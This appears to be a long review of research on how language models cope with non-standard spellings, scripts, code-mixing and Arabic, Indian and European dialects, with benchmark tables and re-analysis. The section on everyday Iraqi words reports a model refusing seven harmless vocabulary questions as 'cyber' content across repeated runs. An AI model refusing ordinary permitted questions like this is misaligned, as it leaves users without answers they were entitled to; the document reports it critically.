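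*Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) tested whether models recognise the same name in Devanagari and in Latin letters. For individual names, the difference in how finely the tokeniser split the two forms barely correlated with the difference in model performance (0.02 with English prompts and 0.06 with Marathi ones). But switching to Latin letters helped slightly more with heavily split names, so splitting probably plays some part.

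How the researchers switched scripts mattered more. When a program converted names to Latin letters, the names were split into fewer pieces, but performance dropped in most of the conditions they tested. Performance improved with the Latin spellings that people use for the same names. The most likely explanation is that a model handles a spelling better when it has seen it often, even if the spelling is split into several pieces.

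Avoiding word pieces doesn't solve the problem either. *TokSuite* includes ByT5, which splits all text into characters. On tests with contractions, compounds and different word endings in English, Italian and Turkish, its loss of accuracy was 0.13, slightly above the average of 0.11 for 14 tokenisers.

### Piedmontese in speakers' own spelling

Piedmontese is an endangered Romance language of north-western Italy with fewer than a million speakers. Its Wikipedia mostly follows a standard orthography, but many speakers don't. For *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography*, Vico and Libovický (2026) collected 145 translations from volunteers, who were asked to translate Italian sentences from FLORES+ into Piedmontese using whatever spelling felt natural. Among respondents, 11% agreed that people follow the standard when they write Piedmontese, and 42% disagreed.

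The researchers tested seven models. For topic classification, a model assigned each sentence to one of seven topics, such as sports or health. The researchers scored translations with chrF++, which counts short runs of characters and words that match a reference translation, so a slightly different spelling earns partial credit.

| Model | Piedmontese tokens per English token | Topic F1, Piedmontese | Topic F1, Italian | Piedmontese to Italian | Italian to Piedmontese |
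|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.71 | 82 | 90 | 66.6 | 33.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.85 | 78 | 85 | 63.8 | 34.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.70 | 77 | 81 | 63.0 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.74 | 77 | 85 | 62.9 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 1.83 | 67 | 77 | 59.4 | 31.1 |
| Tower Plus 9B | 1.72 | 59 | 78 | 57.5 | 31.2 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 1.65 | 58 | 52 | 56.1 | 33.9 |

The larger models did well at topic classification. Gemini's 8-point gap between Piedmontese and Italian amounts to about six sentences, since only 75 had topic labels. Tower Plus lost 19 points between Italian and Piedmontese. Token counts don't explain these differences, since EuroLLM had the worst Piedmontese score even though it had the lowest token count relative to English.

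Models also translated from Piedmontese into Italian about as well as from English or French. This comparison favours Piedmontese, because the volunteers had started from the same Italian sentences that served as references. Translation into French and English is a fairer test, and there the models scored 13 to 15 points lower from Piedmontese than from Italian. Translating the Piedmontese into Italian first raised scores by up to 2 points.

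Scores for translation into Piedmontese were far lower, but they don't measure how bad the translations were. For "It is the biggest acquisition in eBay's history", a volunteer's reference translation was *A l'è la pi granda aquisission ënt la stòria d'ebay*. GPT-4o mini wrote *A l'é la piò gròssa aquisission an sla storia ëd eBay*. Vico and Libovický consider the model's version understandable, but few of its words match the reference exactly. The original Italian sentences, left untranslated, matched the references better than the models' translations did, so a metric based on these matches can't measure the quality of Piedmontese writing.

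The study can't isolate the effect of spelling because it doesn't include the same sentences in standard Piedmontese, where the models might have lost as many points. Most of the volunteers were in their twenties and mainly used Italian, which may have made their spelling closer to Italian and easier for the models. Older people, who are more likely to speak Piedmontese, might write it differently.

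### German and Luxembourgish spellings

South Tyroleans who write in dialect often borrow spelling conventions from standard German. That should help a model trained on a great deal of German, though nobody seems to have measured how much it helps. South Tyrolean belongs to the Bavarian dialect group, and the best evidence on spelling comes from Bavarian in general.

Litschko, Blaschke and colleagues (2025), in *Make Every Letter Count*, used the Bavarian Wikipedia, which encourages contributors to spell as they see fit. For each of 10,000 German words they found the ten most similar-looking Bavarian ones, and native speakers marked which were translations. The German words with a direct match had 2.6 Bavarian spellings each on average. The researchers then asked nine models to turn the Bavarian words back into standard German. The best was Gemma 3 27B, with an accuracy of 58.6% averaged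 over 15 parts of speech. Its mistakes ranged from near misses to unrelated words:

| Bavarian word | Standard German | Gemma's answer |
|---|---|---|
| *Dreifoitichkeit* ("trinity") | *Dreifaltigkeit* | *Dreifältigkeit* (one letter off, not a word) |
| *Iabaprifung* ("audit") | *Überprüfung* | *Jahresprüfung* ("yearly test") |
| *Vameahrung* ("proliferation") | *Vermehrung* | *Wanderung* ("hike") |

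Accuracy fell as the spelling moved further from the standard. Litschko and colleagues measured the difference in spelling with the Levenshtein distance, the fewest letter insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one word into the other. The distance between *zwaasprochig* and *zweisprachig* ("bilingual") is 3. Long words have more letters that can differ, so word length may explain part of the decline. Wikipedia also has many scholarly words that few people would use in a chat.

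A short example of the word in use slightly improved translation in most of the models. A full message gives a model more context than an isolated word does, so 58.6% probably understates how much Bavarian these models can interpret. The study didn't test the strongest commercial models.

Luxembourgish comments show how regular unofficial spelling can be. Lutgen and colleagues represented each word in the RTL comments as a list of numbers based on its letters and the words around it, then grouped words with similar lists. The groups often contained both the correct spelling of a word and its variants, such as *Feeler* ("mistake") and the German spelling *Fehler*. This suggests that a model trained on enough informal text can learn which spellings represent the same word, although the method also used shared letters to group them.

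Other groups contained different words that departed from the official spelling in the same way. One had *dèi*, *wèi* and *mèi* for *déi*, *wéi* and *méi*, and another had *dad* and *wad* for *dat* and *wat*. Random slips wouldn't produce such a pattern. Lutgen and colleagues conclude that these spellings have social meaning. A simpler possibility is that individual writers are consistent, so someone who writes *dad* also writes *wad*.

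### Kurdish and the choice of script

Over 40 million people speak varieties of Kurdish. The two largest are written in different scripts, Northern Kurdish in a Latin-based alphabet and Central Kurdish in an Arabic-based one. This difference alone makes a benchmark score for one a poor guide to how well a model handles the other, and the two also differ in vocabulary and grammar.

Platzgummer and colleagues looked for six varieties in five well-known multilingual test suites. Central Kurdish was in four and Northern Kurdish in three. Southern Kurdish, Laki, Zazaki and Hawrami were in none, though linguists disagree about whether Zazaki and Hawrami count as Kurdish. The researchers didn't test any models on these varieties, so the case study is evidence only of missing tests. Models could perform better or worse than the researchers fear.

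They also warn against serving Southern Kurdish speakers with tools adapted from Central Kurdish. Online, some speakers might switch to Central Kurdish, and others might give up Kurdish for Persian or Arabic. Either would leave even less written Southern Kurdish to train models on.

### How researchers produce and measure code-mixing

Researchers can obtain code-mixed text by collecting posts, asking bilingual people to write or translate it, or having a language model generate it. In *IndicTalk*, Gawande and Singh (2026) used language models to generate 1.3 million conversations in nine Indian languages mixed with English. One model summarised news articles and blog posts in English, and another wrote a dialogue about each summary, for example between two friends or a teacher and a student. The conversations come in two sets, one with the Indian words in native script and the other entirely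 in Latin letters.

Generated text isn't always what people would write. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026), annotators found a model's mixture of Hindi and English fluent, but many outputs included Devanagari script, whereas people mostly type such mixtures in Latin letters. Models also tended to write in a more polished style than the original English.

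A common way to measure mixing is the Code-Mixing Index. If a text has n words, u of them belong to no particular language (such as names), and m come from the most common language:

index = 100 × (1 − m / (n − u))

In *Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega?* ("What do I have to do to get this loan?"), seven of the eight words are Hindi, so the index is 12.5. It reaches 50 when two languages contribute equally, whether they alternate at every word or one fills the first half of the text and the other the second. Researchers therefore also measure the share of word boundaries at which the language changes. In the loan question, it changes at two of seven boundaries, or 29%.

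Both measures need a language label for every word, and language identification makes more errors when both languages use Latin letters. Gawande and Singh removed conversations with too little mixing from their native-script set but couldn't do this reliably for the romanised set. They measured a language change at 44% of word boundaries in the native-script set and 31% in the romanised set. They attribute the lower figure to labelling errors, although the romanised conversations could also contain less mixing, since the model wrote the two sets separately.

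### What Indi-RomCoM found

In *Indi-RomCoM*, Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on romanised mixtures of English with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil. They took 100 items for each of seven tasks and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to replace English words at three levels, labelled 25%, 50% and 75%. The table shows average accuracy for seven of the models, and how often they answered mostly in English despite being told to answer in the language of the question.

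| Model | English | 25% level | 50% level | 75% level | Replies mostly in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7% | 63.4% | 61.9% | 61.2% | 35.9% |
| Sarvam-30B | 64.2% | 59.8% | 57.3% | 56.1% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4% | 56.2% | 54.8% | 54.1% | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.6% | 51.5% | 50.6% | 50.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.3% | 46.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 54.4% |
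| Mistral-3B | 37.2% | 24.8% | 22.1% | 19.7% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.5% | 34.7% | 34.0% | 33.8% | 92.0% |

Most of the loss came at the first step. Claude lost 5.3 points between English and 25% mixing, and only another 2.2 points by 75%. For most models the later steps made little difference, although Das and colleagues describe a severe decline as mixing increases. Three worked examples in the prompt raised Claude's accuracy by about 6 points in both English and the heaviest mixture, so the gap between them barely changed.

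The levels were also much closer together than their labels suggest. The average share of words replaced was 25%, 29% and 36% at the three levels. Excluding the toxicity task, where the share was over 80% at every level, the average rose only from 13% to 24%. In the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, less than 1% of words were replaced at the lowest level. Das and colleagues also changed the language of the instructions and required models to reply in the mixture. Either change could account for part of the first drop.

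Accuracy was highest on arithmetic word problems, at up to about 80% for Llama 3.1 70B. These problems kept their numbers and names, and few of their words were replaced. Sentiment analysis gave the most consistent results across models, perhaps because product reviews often mix languages naturally. Word analogies and toxicity detection gave the worst results. Das and colleagues interpret the toxicity result as a safety gap, but they explain in their appendix that they mixed only the label and the explanation, not the toxic text. One of their printed examples does contain mixed toxic text. The result is therefore weak evidence that models miss abuse in mixed language.

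Some items are also unlike what people would type. One Tamil example spells the word for "question" as *ghelvi*, but Tamil speakers normally write *kelvi*. Odd transliterations like this can make a model look worse than it would on real messages. Three models from two companies have identical scores at every level, almost certainly because of a reporting error, so the table omits them.

### Script and mixing have different effects

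*Indi-RomCoM* changes script and language together, so it can't show which causes the loss. *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR* (2026) separates them by giving models the same content in native script, in Latin letters without mixing, and as a mixture with English. Switching to Latin letters alone helped little. Mixing in English improved accuracy by 10 to 20% over both other versions.

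This finding seems to contradict *Indi-RomCoM* because the two studies start from different baselines. A model that is best at English does worse when Hindi words replace English ones in a text, and better when English words are added to a Hindi text. A bilingual user may therefore get better answers by mixing the languages than by writing only in Hindi, but worse answers than by writing only in English.

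In *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for sorting requests, a fine-tuned English-based model got 96.2% of the romanised and mixed items right but only 73.6% of those in native scripts. It could probably rely on the English words in the first set. The two sets contain different items, so difficulty may explain some of the gap, but someone who saw only the first score would badly overestimate how well the model handles the native-script text.

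### Normalising text before the model reads it

Normalisation means converting text to a standard spelling or script. A system can normalise a message before passing it to a model, so the model receives the kind of text it handles best.

Even a small language can have a good normaliser. *Text normalization for low-resource languages* (2022) describes one for Ligurian, another endangered language of Italy. The researchers trained it on 4,394 sentence pairs, and on average it got fewer than 3% of characters wrong, even when it wasn't given the text's spelling conventions. If errors fell at random, a 3% rate would still affect about one five-letter word in seven, but errors tend to cluster, so the true share is probably lower.

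Normalising script can also recover much of the lost performance. In *Script Gap* (2025), which used messages to an Indian maternal-health service, converting romanised messages to native script raised one model's F1 from 70.5 to 78.0, almost matching its 78.2 on messages written in native script. *Same Entity, Different Script* automatically converted names from native script to Latin letters, which usually made results worse. Normalisation works only if it produces forms that the model has often seen.

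In 2025, Lutgen and colleagues developed a test of how normalisation models handle particular spelling variants in Luxembourgish. A model that fixes common typos but fails on a regional form can still have a good overall error rate. Such failures matter because a wrong correction can be worse than none. If a system turned *Iabaprifung* into *Jahresprüfung*, the next model would receive a correctly spelled sentence about a yearly test, with no sign that the writer had meant an audit.

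Correct normalisation also loses information. Changing the Luxembourgish *öng* to *eng*, or *muar* to *muer*, removes evidence of how the writer speaks. This hardly matters for a question about opening hours, but it matters for studying regional speech or helping someone write to friends in their own voice. Platzgummer and colleagues point out that dialect helps South Tyroleans express where they belong.

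A normaliser also needs a standard, and speakers may not agree on one. In the Piedmontese survey, 54% of respondents thought the language had a standard and 25% thought it had none. Normalising Southern Kurdish to Central Kurdish would replace one variety with another, which is closer to translation than to fixing spelling.

Researchers in South Tyrol adapted OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper to transcribe dialect recordings into standard German, and its word error rate fell from 56% to 12%. The transcripts make the recordings accessible to people who don't know the dialect, and translation software can use them as input. The trade-off is that they are no use to Platzgummer, who would like transcripts in dialect for her research.

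Many speakers might accept that loss for everyday use. Platzgummer and colleagues cite a survey of 327 speakers of German dialects, who cared more about technology that understands dialect than about technology that produces it. A system could normalise a copy of a speaker's message, keep the original in case the normaliser makes mistakes, and reply in standard German.

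## Regional dialects and the spoken language

A model can understand a dialect without being able to write it, and it can do both but still get many facts wrong about the place where people speak it. Some tests combine these abilities in one score. The best evidence for separating them comes from Arabic, because several research groups have given models the same questions in standard Arabic and in dialect.

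### The same exam questions in five dialects

*DIALECTALARABICMMLU* (Altakrori, Habash and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,135 multiple-choice questions from an English exam covering 32 subjects, from anatomy to international law. Native or near-native speakers translated them into Egyptian, Moroccan, Saudi, Syrian and Emirati Arabic. There are also English and standard Arabic versions. Because the content is the same in every version, a difference in score comes from the language variety or the quality of the translation.

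The researchers tested 19 open models with about 1 to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The table shows the models' average accuracy and each dialect version's vocabulary overlap with the standard version. Overlap is the number of distinct words that appear in both versions divided by the number that appear in either.

| Version | Average accuracy | Difference from standard Arabic | Word overlap with standard Arabic |
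|---|---|---|---|
| English | 62.8% | +10.9 | |
| Standard Arabic | 51.9% | | |
| Emirati | 49.8% | −2.1 | 0.61 |
| Egyptian | 48.9% | −3.0 | 0.59 |
| Saudi | 48.2% | −3.7 | 0.70 |
| Syrian | 46.6% | −5.3 | 0.51 |
| Moroccan | 45.0% | −6.9 | 0.41 |

On average, the models scored 4.2 points lower on the dialects than on standard Arabic, and 10.9 points lower on standard Arabic than on English. Moroccan had the largest dialect gap and shared the least vocabulary with standard Arabic. Saudi shares the most but came third among the dialects, so more shared vocabulary didn't always mean a smaller gap.

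Because the questions have four options, lucky guesses make the dialect gap look smaller than it is. If the models guessed at random whenever they couldn't answer a question, they could answer about 36% of the questions without guessing in standard Arabic and 30% in dialect, a drop of about one-sixth.

Exam questions may also be closer to standard Arabic than everyday speech is. The translators had instructions to keep standard terms where a speaker would naturally use them, and technical subjects have many such terms. Altakrori and colleagues note that an earlier study of travel phrases found Saudi Arabic much further from the standard than they did.

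### Newer models on paired tests

*Evaluating Jev on Arabic* (Elsafty, Deußer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer systems and three more paired tests. Jev is an online service that chooses from a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Gemma-4-31B is an open model from Google, and Jais-2-8B is a smaller model built for Arabic. Each cell shows accuracy in standard Arabic, then in dialect.

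| Test | Gemma-4-31B | Jev 1.14.0 | Jais-2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (Belebele) | 94.4% → 89.6% | 95.6% → 89.9% | 82.1% → 73.2% |
| Topic of a sentence (SIB-200) | 88.8% → 88.1% | 87.7% → 87.3% | 81.2% → 80.0% |
| Exam questions (DialectalArabicMMLU) | 79.0% → 75.5% | 84.8% → 81.1% | 53.2% → 49.4% |
| Bank customers' requests (Palestinian only) | 75.9% → 71.5% | 74.9% → 66.9% | 20.4% → 16.6% |

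Dialect hardly affected the models' ability to name a sentence's topic, probably because a few key words are enough for that. Dialect mattered more when they had to understand a whole passage. Gemma got 5.6% of the Belebele questions wrong in standard Arabic and 10.4% in dialect, so its errors nearly doubled even though its accuracy fell by only about 5 points.

On the exam questions, after the same correction for guessing, Gemma lost about one in sixteen of its correct answers in standard Arabic, while the older models lost one in six. The gaps in points are similar, at 3.4 for Gemma and 4.2 for the older models, because Gemma had far more correct answers to begin with.

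A small or shrinking gap between standard Arabic and dialect scores can also mislead. Jais-2-8B had the smallest gap on bank requests, but it got hardly any of them right in either variety. Jev's gap on the exam questions shrank from 4.6 to 3.6 points between two versions, mostly because the newer version did worse in standard Arabic, while its dialect accuracy stayed at 81.1%.

Averages over dialects also hide large differences between them. On Belebele, Jev lost 2.8 points in Egyptian Arabic and 8.6 in Mesopotamian Arabic, the variety spoken in Iraq. On the exam questions, it lost 1.7 points in Saudi Arabic and 7.2 in Moroccan Arabic. Translation quality may explain some of these differences.

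A model built for Arabic isn't necessarily better at understanding dialect than a general-purpose model. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a newer family of Arabic-focused models, reports that Gemma-4-31B scored about 11 points higher than the family's similarly sized model on DialectalArabicMMLU.

The paired comparison included none of the leading chatbots, and Gemma and Jais had to answer without reasoning first. Stronger models may lose less, but the main evidence on them comes from Iraq, and its main result is much less encouraging than these figures.

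### What the Iraqi gap consists of

In *Mizan*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) tested 27 systems in September 2026 on questions that Iraqis had written for the test rather than translated from English. The researchers belong to a national team that is building a language model for the Iraqi state. They report that most systems scored 14 to 18 points lower on the Iraqi part than on the standard Arabic part. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released three days before the test, scored 100.0 in standard Arabic and 84.4 in Iraqi.

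The standard Arabic score comes from 40 multiple-choice questions, half on comprehension and half on general knowledge. The Iraqi score has three components with 50 items each:

- multiple-choice questions on the dialect, such as what *hassa* ("now") means in a sentence
- multiple-choice questions on Iraqi history, geography, institutions and popular culture
- simulated official letters, from which the model has to extract six fields, such as the reference number and the required action

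The results table gives only the average of the three Iraqi components, but the letters must be included for that average to fit the other published figures. A system's overall score is the average of five components, two standard and three Iraqi. For Astra, (2 × 100 + 3 × 84.4) / 5 gives 90.6, which matches the published 90.7 apart from rounding. If the Iraqi score covered only the two multiple-choice tests, the overall score would be about 84.5.

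Alseelawi and Aljumaily give Astra's score on the letters as 53.7, so its average on the other two Iraqi tests follows:

- total for the three Iraqi tests: 84.4 × 3 = 253.2
- total without the letters: 253.2 − 53.7 = 199.5
- average of the two multiple-choice tests: 199.5 / 2 ≈ 99.8

Astra answered almost every question about Iraqi words and facts correctly. Its average on these questions works out to 99.8, which is impossible with 50 questions per test, so one of the published figures must be slightly off. Its score of 53.7 on official letters accounts for (100 − 53.7) / 3 = 15.4 points of its 15.6-point gap. Official letters are normally written in formal Arabic, so the apparent dialect gap is mostly a problem with formal documents.

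The other systems all scored between about 32 and 56 on the letters, so the same method gives a range for what they can have scored on the multiple-choice tests.

| System | Standard Arabic | Published Iraqi score | Iraqi multiple-choice average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 84.4 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0 | 82.0 | 95 to 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0 | 79.1 | 90 to 100 |
| Ministral 8B | 90.0 | 73.9 | 83 to 95 |
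| ALLaM 7B | 80.0 | 64.7 | 69 to 81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.0 | 61.2 | 64 to 76 |

The strongest models have little or no gap left on these questions. Llama 3.1 8B still has a gap of at least 4 points, but there are so few questions that this could be chance. The two parts of the test also contain different questions, so even a real gap might come from one part having harder content.

The letters do show a weakness, but it's hard to tell how serious it is. A score of 53.7 means getting about three of the six fields right. Some errors would matter in an office, such as inventing a value for a field that the letter leaves out. Others are matters of convention, such as copying the whole letterhead when the expected answer is just the issuing office, or paraphrasing the required action. Alseelawi and Aljumaily acknowledge that their strict marking may give too little credit for partly correct answers.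 They also haven't tested any people, so nobody knows whether an experienced Iraqi clerk would score 95 or 70.

A near-perfect score on the dialect questions also has limits. Even a model that answers 50 out of 50 correctly could have a true accuracy of about 93%. The questions mostly cover Baghdad and the south, and none are from Mosul yet. Many are about single words and expressions, and Jev's 8.6-point loss on Belebele suggests that whole passages in Iraqi Arabic can be harder.

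Alseelawi and Aljumaily also conclude that Arabic specialisation mostly improves standard Arabic. They write that two Arabic-focused models, ALLaM 7B and SILMA 9B, match the general-purpose Ministral 8B in standard Arabic but fall behind it in Iraqi. In their table, however, both specialised models score 80 in standard Arabic and Ministral scores 90. The specialised models also score lower in Iraqi, and the gap between standard Arabic and Iraqi scores is about the same for all three models. The researchers also ran the specialised models in a compressed form, which can reduce accuracy.

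### Everyday words that triggered a refusal

Claude Fable 5 scored 100.0 in standard Arabic but only 77.3 in Iraqi Arabic, well below Claude Opus 5. Alseelawi and Aljumaily checked the individual answers and found that Fable 5 had left seven Iraqi questions blank. All seven were about everyday words and expressions, including *khosh* ("good"), *jahhal* ("children") and *chaykhana* (a traditional tea house). Anthropic's API marked each one as a refusal in the category "cyber" and mentioned restrictions on harmful cyber content in its explanation.

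Fable 5 refused the same seven questions in three separate runs, and sending them directly to Anthropic instead of through an intermediary made no difference. It refused no questions in standard Arabic. None of the other 26 systems, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, refused any question.

Each question is worth two points on its test, so the seven refusals lowered Fable 5's Iraqi average by about 4.7 points. If it had answered them correctly, it would have scored 82.0, the same as Opus 5. Its low score therefore came from the refusals, not from weaker ability in the dialect.

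Alseelawi and Aljumaily suggest that Anthropic developed its safety measures without enough dialect text, so they flag ordinary Iraqi words as suspicious. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by putting the same words into different sentences or asking about everyday words from other dialects. There were also few cases. Six of the refusals were among the 50 comprehension questions, a rate of 12%, but with so few questions the true rate for similar ones could be about 6% to 24%. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, which may behave differently.

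To a user, an unexplained refusal is as unhelpful as a wrong answer. A developer who tested Fable 5 only in standard Arabic would have seen a perfect score and no refusals.

### Naming a dialect and understanding it

Researchers were testing language technology on dialects long before the current chatbots. In 2024, DIALECTBENCH combined existing datasets for 281 varieties and found large performance gaps between standard and non-standard ones, but the models it tested are now well out of date. Much of the older work on Arabic dialects dealt with identification, where a program has to name the dialect of a text. Some recent studies still use results on that task as evidence of how well chatbots handle dialects.

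In *INDIC-DIALECT*, Sharma, Ravikiran and colleagues (2026) had native speakers translate 1,000 Hindi sentences into Odia and 11 regional dialects of northern and eastern India. When asked to identify a sentence's dialect, GPT-4o got an F1 score of 4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 19.6, while IndicBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on their data, got 89.8. The researchers conclude that general-purpose models don't automatically handle underrepresented dialects.

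The comparison favored IndicBERT, which chose among labels it had learned from hundreds of examples of each dialect. The chatbots had to name the dialect without seeing a list, so a reasonable alternative name could count as wrong. Some sentences also don't contain enough information to identify the dialect. One printed example, a sentence about cosmic rays, is word for word the same in standard Hindi and in the dialect of Meerut, so a chatbot that answered "Hindi" would be marked wrong.

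Sharma and colleagues also built a comprehension test, in which a model picks the correct standard translation of a dialect sentence from four similar options. They report a score for IndicBERT, 77.5, but none for the chatbots. On the dialects of Uttar Pradesh, IndicBERT had its lowest score for identification (71.7) but its highest for comprehension (80.8), which shows how different the two tasks are. These dialects are close to standard Hindi, which makes them easy to understand but also easy to confuse with one another.

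Altakrori and colleagues found a more extreme case in Arabic. Nile-Chat-12B identified only 0.5% of the Emirati questions as Emirati, yet it answered 62.5% of them correctly, more than any of the other 18 models. Across all the models, the link between identifying dialects and answering questions in them was moderate and not statistically significant. Naming the dialect in the prompt lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

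Dialect identification matters for tasks such as sorting training text or choosing which dialect to reply in, but a poor score on it is weak evidence that a model will misunderstand a message.

### Local facts and idioms

*Information Asymmetry Across Language Varieties* (Pei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know what local communities write about. It compares the Bavarian Wikipedia with the German one, and the Cantonese Wikipedia with the Mandarin one, to find facts that are in the introduction of a local article but missing from the introduction of its standard counterpart. This produced 178 questions from the Bavarian Wikipedia, written in standard German, and 294 from the Cantonese Wikipedia, written in Mandarin. One question is where the name of the Hiatamadl, a folk dance, comes from. The answer is a song about a shepherd girl.

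Six open models answered the questions first without help and then with the introduction of the local article provided. The table gives the range across the models.

| | Correct without help | Correct with the local introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cantonese | 8% to 20% | 69% to 89% |
| Bavarian | 12% to 24% | 60% to 81% |

The models could process both varieties reasonably well but lacked the facts. Without a supporting text, Qwen2.5-72B answered that the dance's name came from a dialect near Vienna and meant "here we dance". When given the Bavarian text, it named the song correctly.

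Five of the six models gave slightly fewer correct answers when the Cantonese introductions were first translated into Mandarin, so difficulty reading Cantonese did not cause their errors. The Bavarian results are lower, and Pei and colleagues suspect that the models are worse at extracting information from Bavarian.

The low scores without help aren't necessarily due to the dialects either. The researchers chose facts missing from the introduction of the matching standard-language article, and models might do just as badly on equally obscure facts from the German Wikipedia. Fewer than half of the articles were about the local region. Others covered topics such as Japanese footballers and the Doppler effect, and the questions about local topics were no harder than the rest.

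The study's questions were in the standard language, so it doesn't cover questions in dialect or speech. Pei and colleagues mention a 2021 benchmark of spoken dialect questions by Faisal and colleagues, on which models performed much worse for certain dialects. The models tested long predate current chatbots, and speech recognition adds its own errors.

Understanding an idiom takes local knowledge as well as the meanings of its words. In *Beyond Fluency*, Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models on 31 questions in Saudi dialect. In one question, a brother says, literally, "blue the grocery and come", meaning that he wants the listener to dash to the shop. Another is about a phrase that reads literally as "may God whiten your face" but is used to thank or praise someone.

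Saudi experts listed the points a good answer should contain, gave each a weight, and subtracted penalties for errors. An answer that earned 7 out of 10 points but lost 3 for a made-up origin would score 40%. On average, Kimi K3 scored 53.1%, GPT-5.6 52.6%, Gemini 3.7 50.7% and Claude Opus 5 42.7%.

These figures don't mean that the models misunderstand half of what Saudis say. The researchers, from the company Perle, tried each question on a model beforehand and revised or dropped any that it answered perfectly. The marking was strict, since even the easiest question averaged only 71%. Almost a quarter of the errors were unnecessary additions or formatting problems, which can happen in any language. The researchers didn't include a standard Arabic version for comparison or report how far the markers agreed.

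Still, some of the mistakes were serious. Each model gave at least one answer that lost more points in penalties than it earned, and three of the four scored below zero on a metaphor from the Hijaz, the western region around Mecca and Jeddah. The leading models appear to handle common expressions well but to be less reliable on rare, highly local ones. The study used only 31 questions, chosen for their difficulty, so its results can't show how often such mistakes would affect an ordinary conversation.

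### Writing in dialect

Models often reply in standard Arabic even when a user writes in dialect. One possible reason is that they process dialect internally as a kind of standard Arabic. In *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?*, Sallouh, Popovič and Färber (2026) tested this idea on five mostly older and smaller models. They gave the models the same sentences in standard Arabic and 25 city dialects, then compared the numbers each model uses internally to represent the words.

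The models' representations of dialect words were not drawn towards the standard Arabic ones, which suggests that the models were not converting dialect into standard Arabic. With 26 varieties, an even split would give each one 3.8% of the attraction, and standard Arabic's share was close to that. The varieties overlapped a lot, but none was at the centre. Sallouh and colleagues suggest that models may tend to reply in standard Arabic because it makes up a large share of their training data or because its spelling is more consistent, but they did not test either explanation.

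Asking for a dialect by name often improves translation. Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026), in *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, tested 17 models (16 according to their text) on translation between English and 16 varieties of Arabic: standard Arabic and the dialects of 15 countries. For translation into Arabic, they asked each model either just for Arabic or for the dialect of a particular country. The table shows BLEU scores for GPT-4.1 mini, which are comparable only within a row.

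| Reference translations | Prompt asks for "Arabic" | Prompt names the variety |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | 16.6 | 16.4 |
| Egyptian | 6.0 | 23.6 |
| Syrian | 4.8 | 20.8 |
| Iraqi | 5.9 | 14.6 |
| Moroccan | 3.2 | 10.6 |
| Tunisian | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Omani | 21.0 | 18.6 |

Naming the dialect in the prompt roughly quadrupled the Egyptian and Syrian scores. Omani was the exception, possibly because its reference translations are close to standard Arabic. Many other models scored below 10 for most dialects even when the prompt named them, although most models could translate well from dialect into English.

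BLEU can score correct translations too low when spelling varies, so Jon and colleagues also had 100 Egyptian Arabic translations from each of four models rated by hand. Each translation was scored from 0 to 100 for accuracy and for how closely it matched the Egyptian dialect.

| Model | Accuracy | Egyptian dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96.3 | 96.0 |
| Jais-2-70B | 94.6 | 98.5 |
| Command R (August 2024) | 93.4 | 86.8 |
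| EuroLLM 9B | 93.0 | 36.4 |

All four models conveyed the meaning about equally well, but EuroLLM mostly wrote standard Arabic rather than the dialect. Its translation might satisfy someone who only needed to understand it, but would sound odd in a message to a friend in Cairo.

COMET, a common automatic measure, uses a trained model to estimate translation quality. Jon and colleagues found that it scored standard Arabic higher even when they had asked for dialect, so it would give EuroLLM higher scores for translating into standard Arabic instead. A developer who relied on COMET could choose a model that doesn't produce the dialect users request.

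The good results for Egyptian may not carry over to other dialects. The sentences come from a public dataset that some of the models may have seen in training, so the low scores are more reliable than the high ones. GPT-4.1 mini is also several generations old, so current models may write dialect better.

The Iraqi benchmark includes 50 writing tasks and 50 translation tasks that could show whether they do. Among other things, the judges will look for standard Arabic with a few dialect words added. Alseelawi and Aljumaily have collected the answers, including GPT-6 Astra's, but had not published scores for them when they released the other results.

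## Politeness levels, informal style and the speech of social groups

In Javanese, which has about 91 million speakers, even the most common words change with register. "Me" is *aku* when speaking to a friend but *kula* when speaking to a boss, a parent or a stranger. Speakers call the casual register Ngoko and the polite one Krama, and choosing the wrong one can sound rude or awkward.

### Polite and casual Javanese

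*LORAXBENCH* (Aji and Cohn, 2025) tests language models on six tasks in 20 languages of Indonesia. It has both polite and casual versions for Javanese, Sundanese and Madurese. Professional translators worked from Indonesian rather than English, so the questions are about things familiar in Indonesia.

The two Javanese versions share 2,130 distinct words out of 5,247, an overlap of 0.41. Moroccan and standard Arabic had the same overlap in the exam questions of Altakrori and colleagues. These figures depend on the kind and amount of text, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that changing the politeness level can alter as much vocabulary as changing the dialect.

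The table shows scores for four of the 21 models, first in casual and then in polite Javanese. Translation scores are chrF++, and the rest are accuracy.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 3 12B | Sahabat-AI | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a likely cause or effect | 91.8 → 90.4 | 80.3 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 74.8 | 60.0 → 54.0 |
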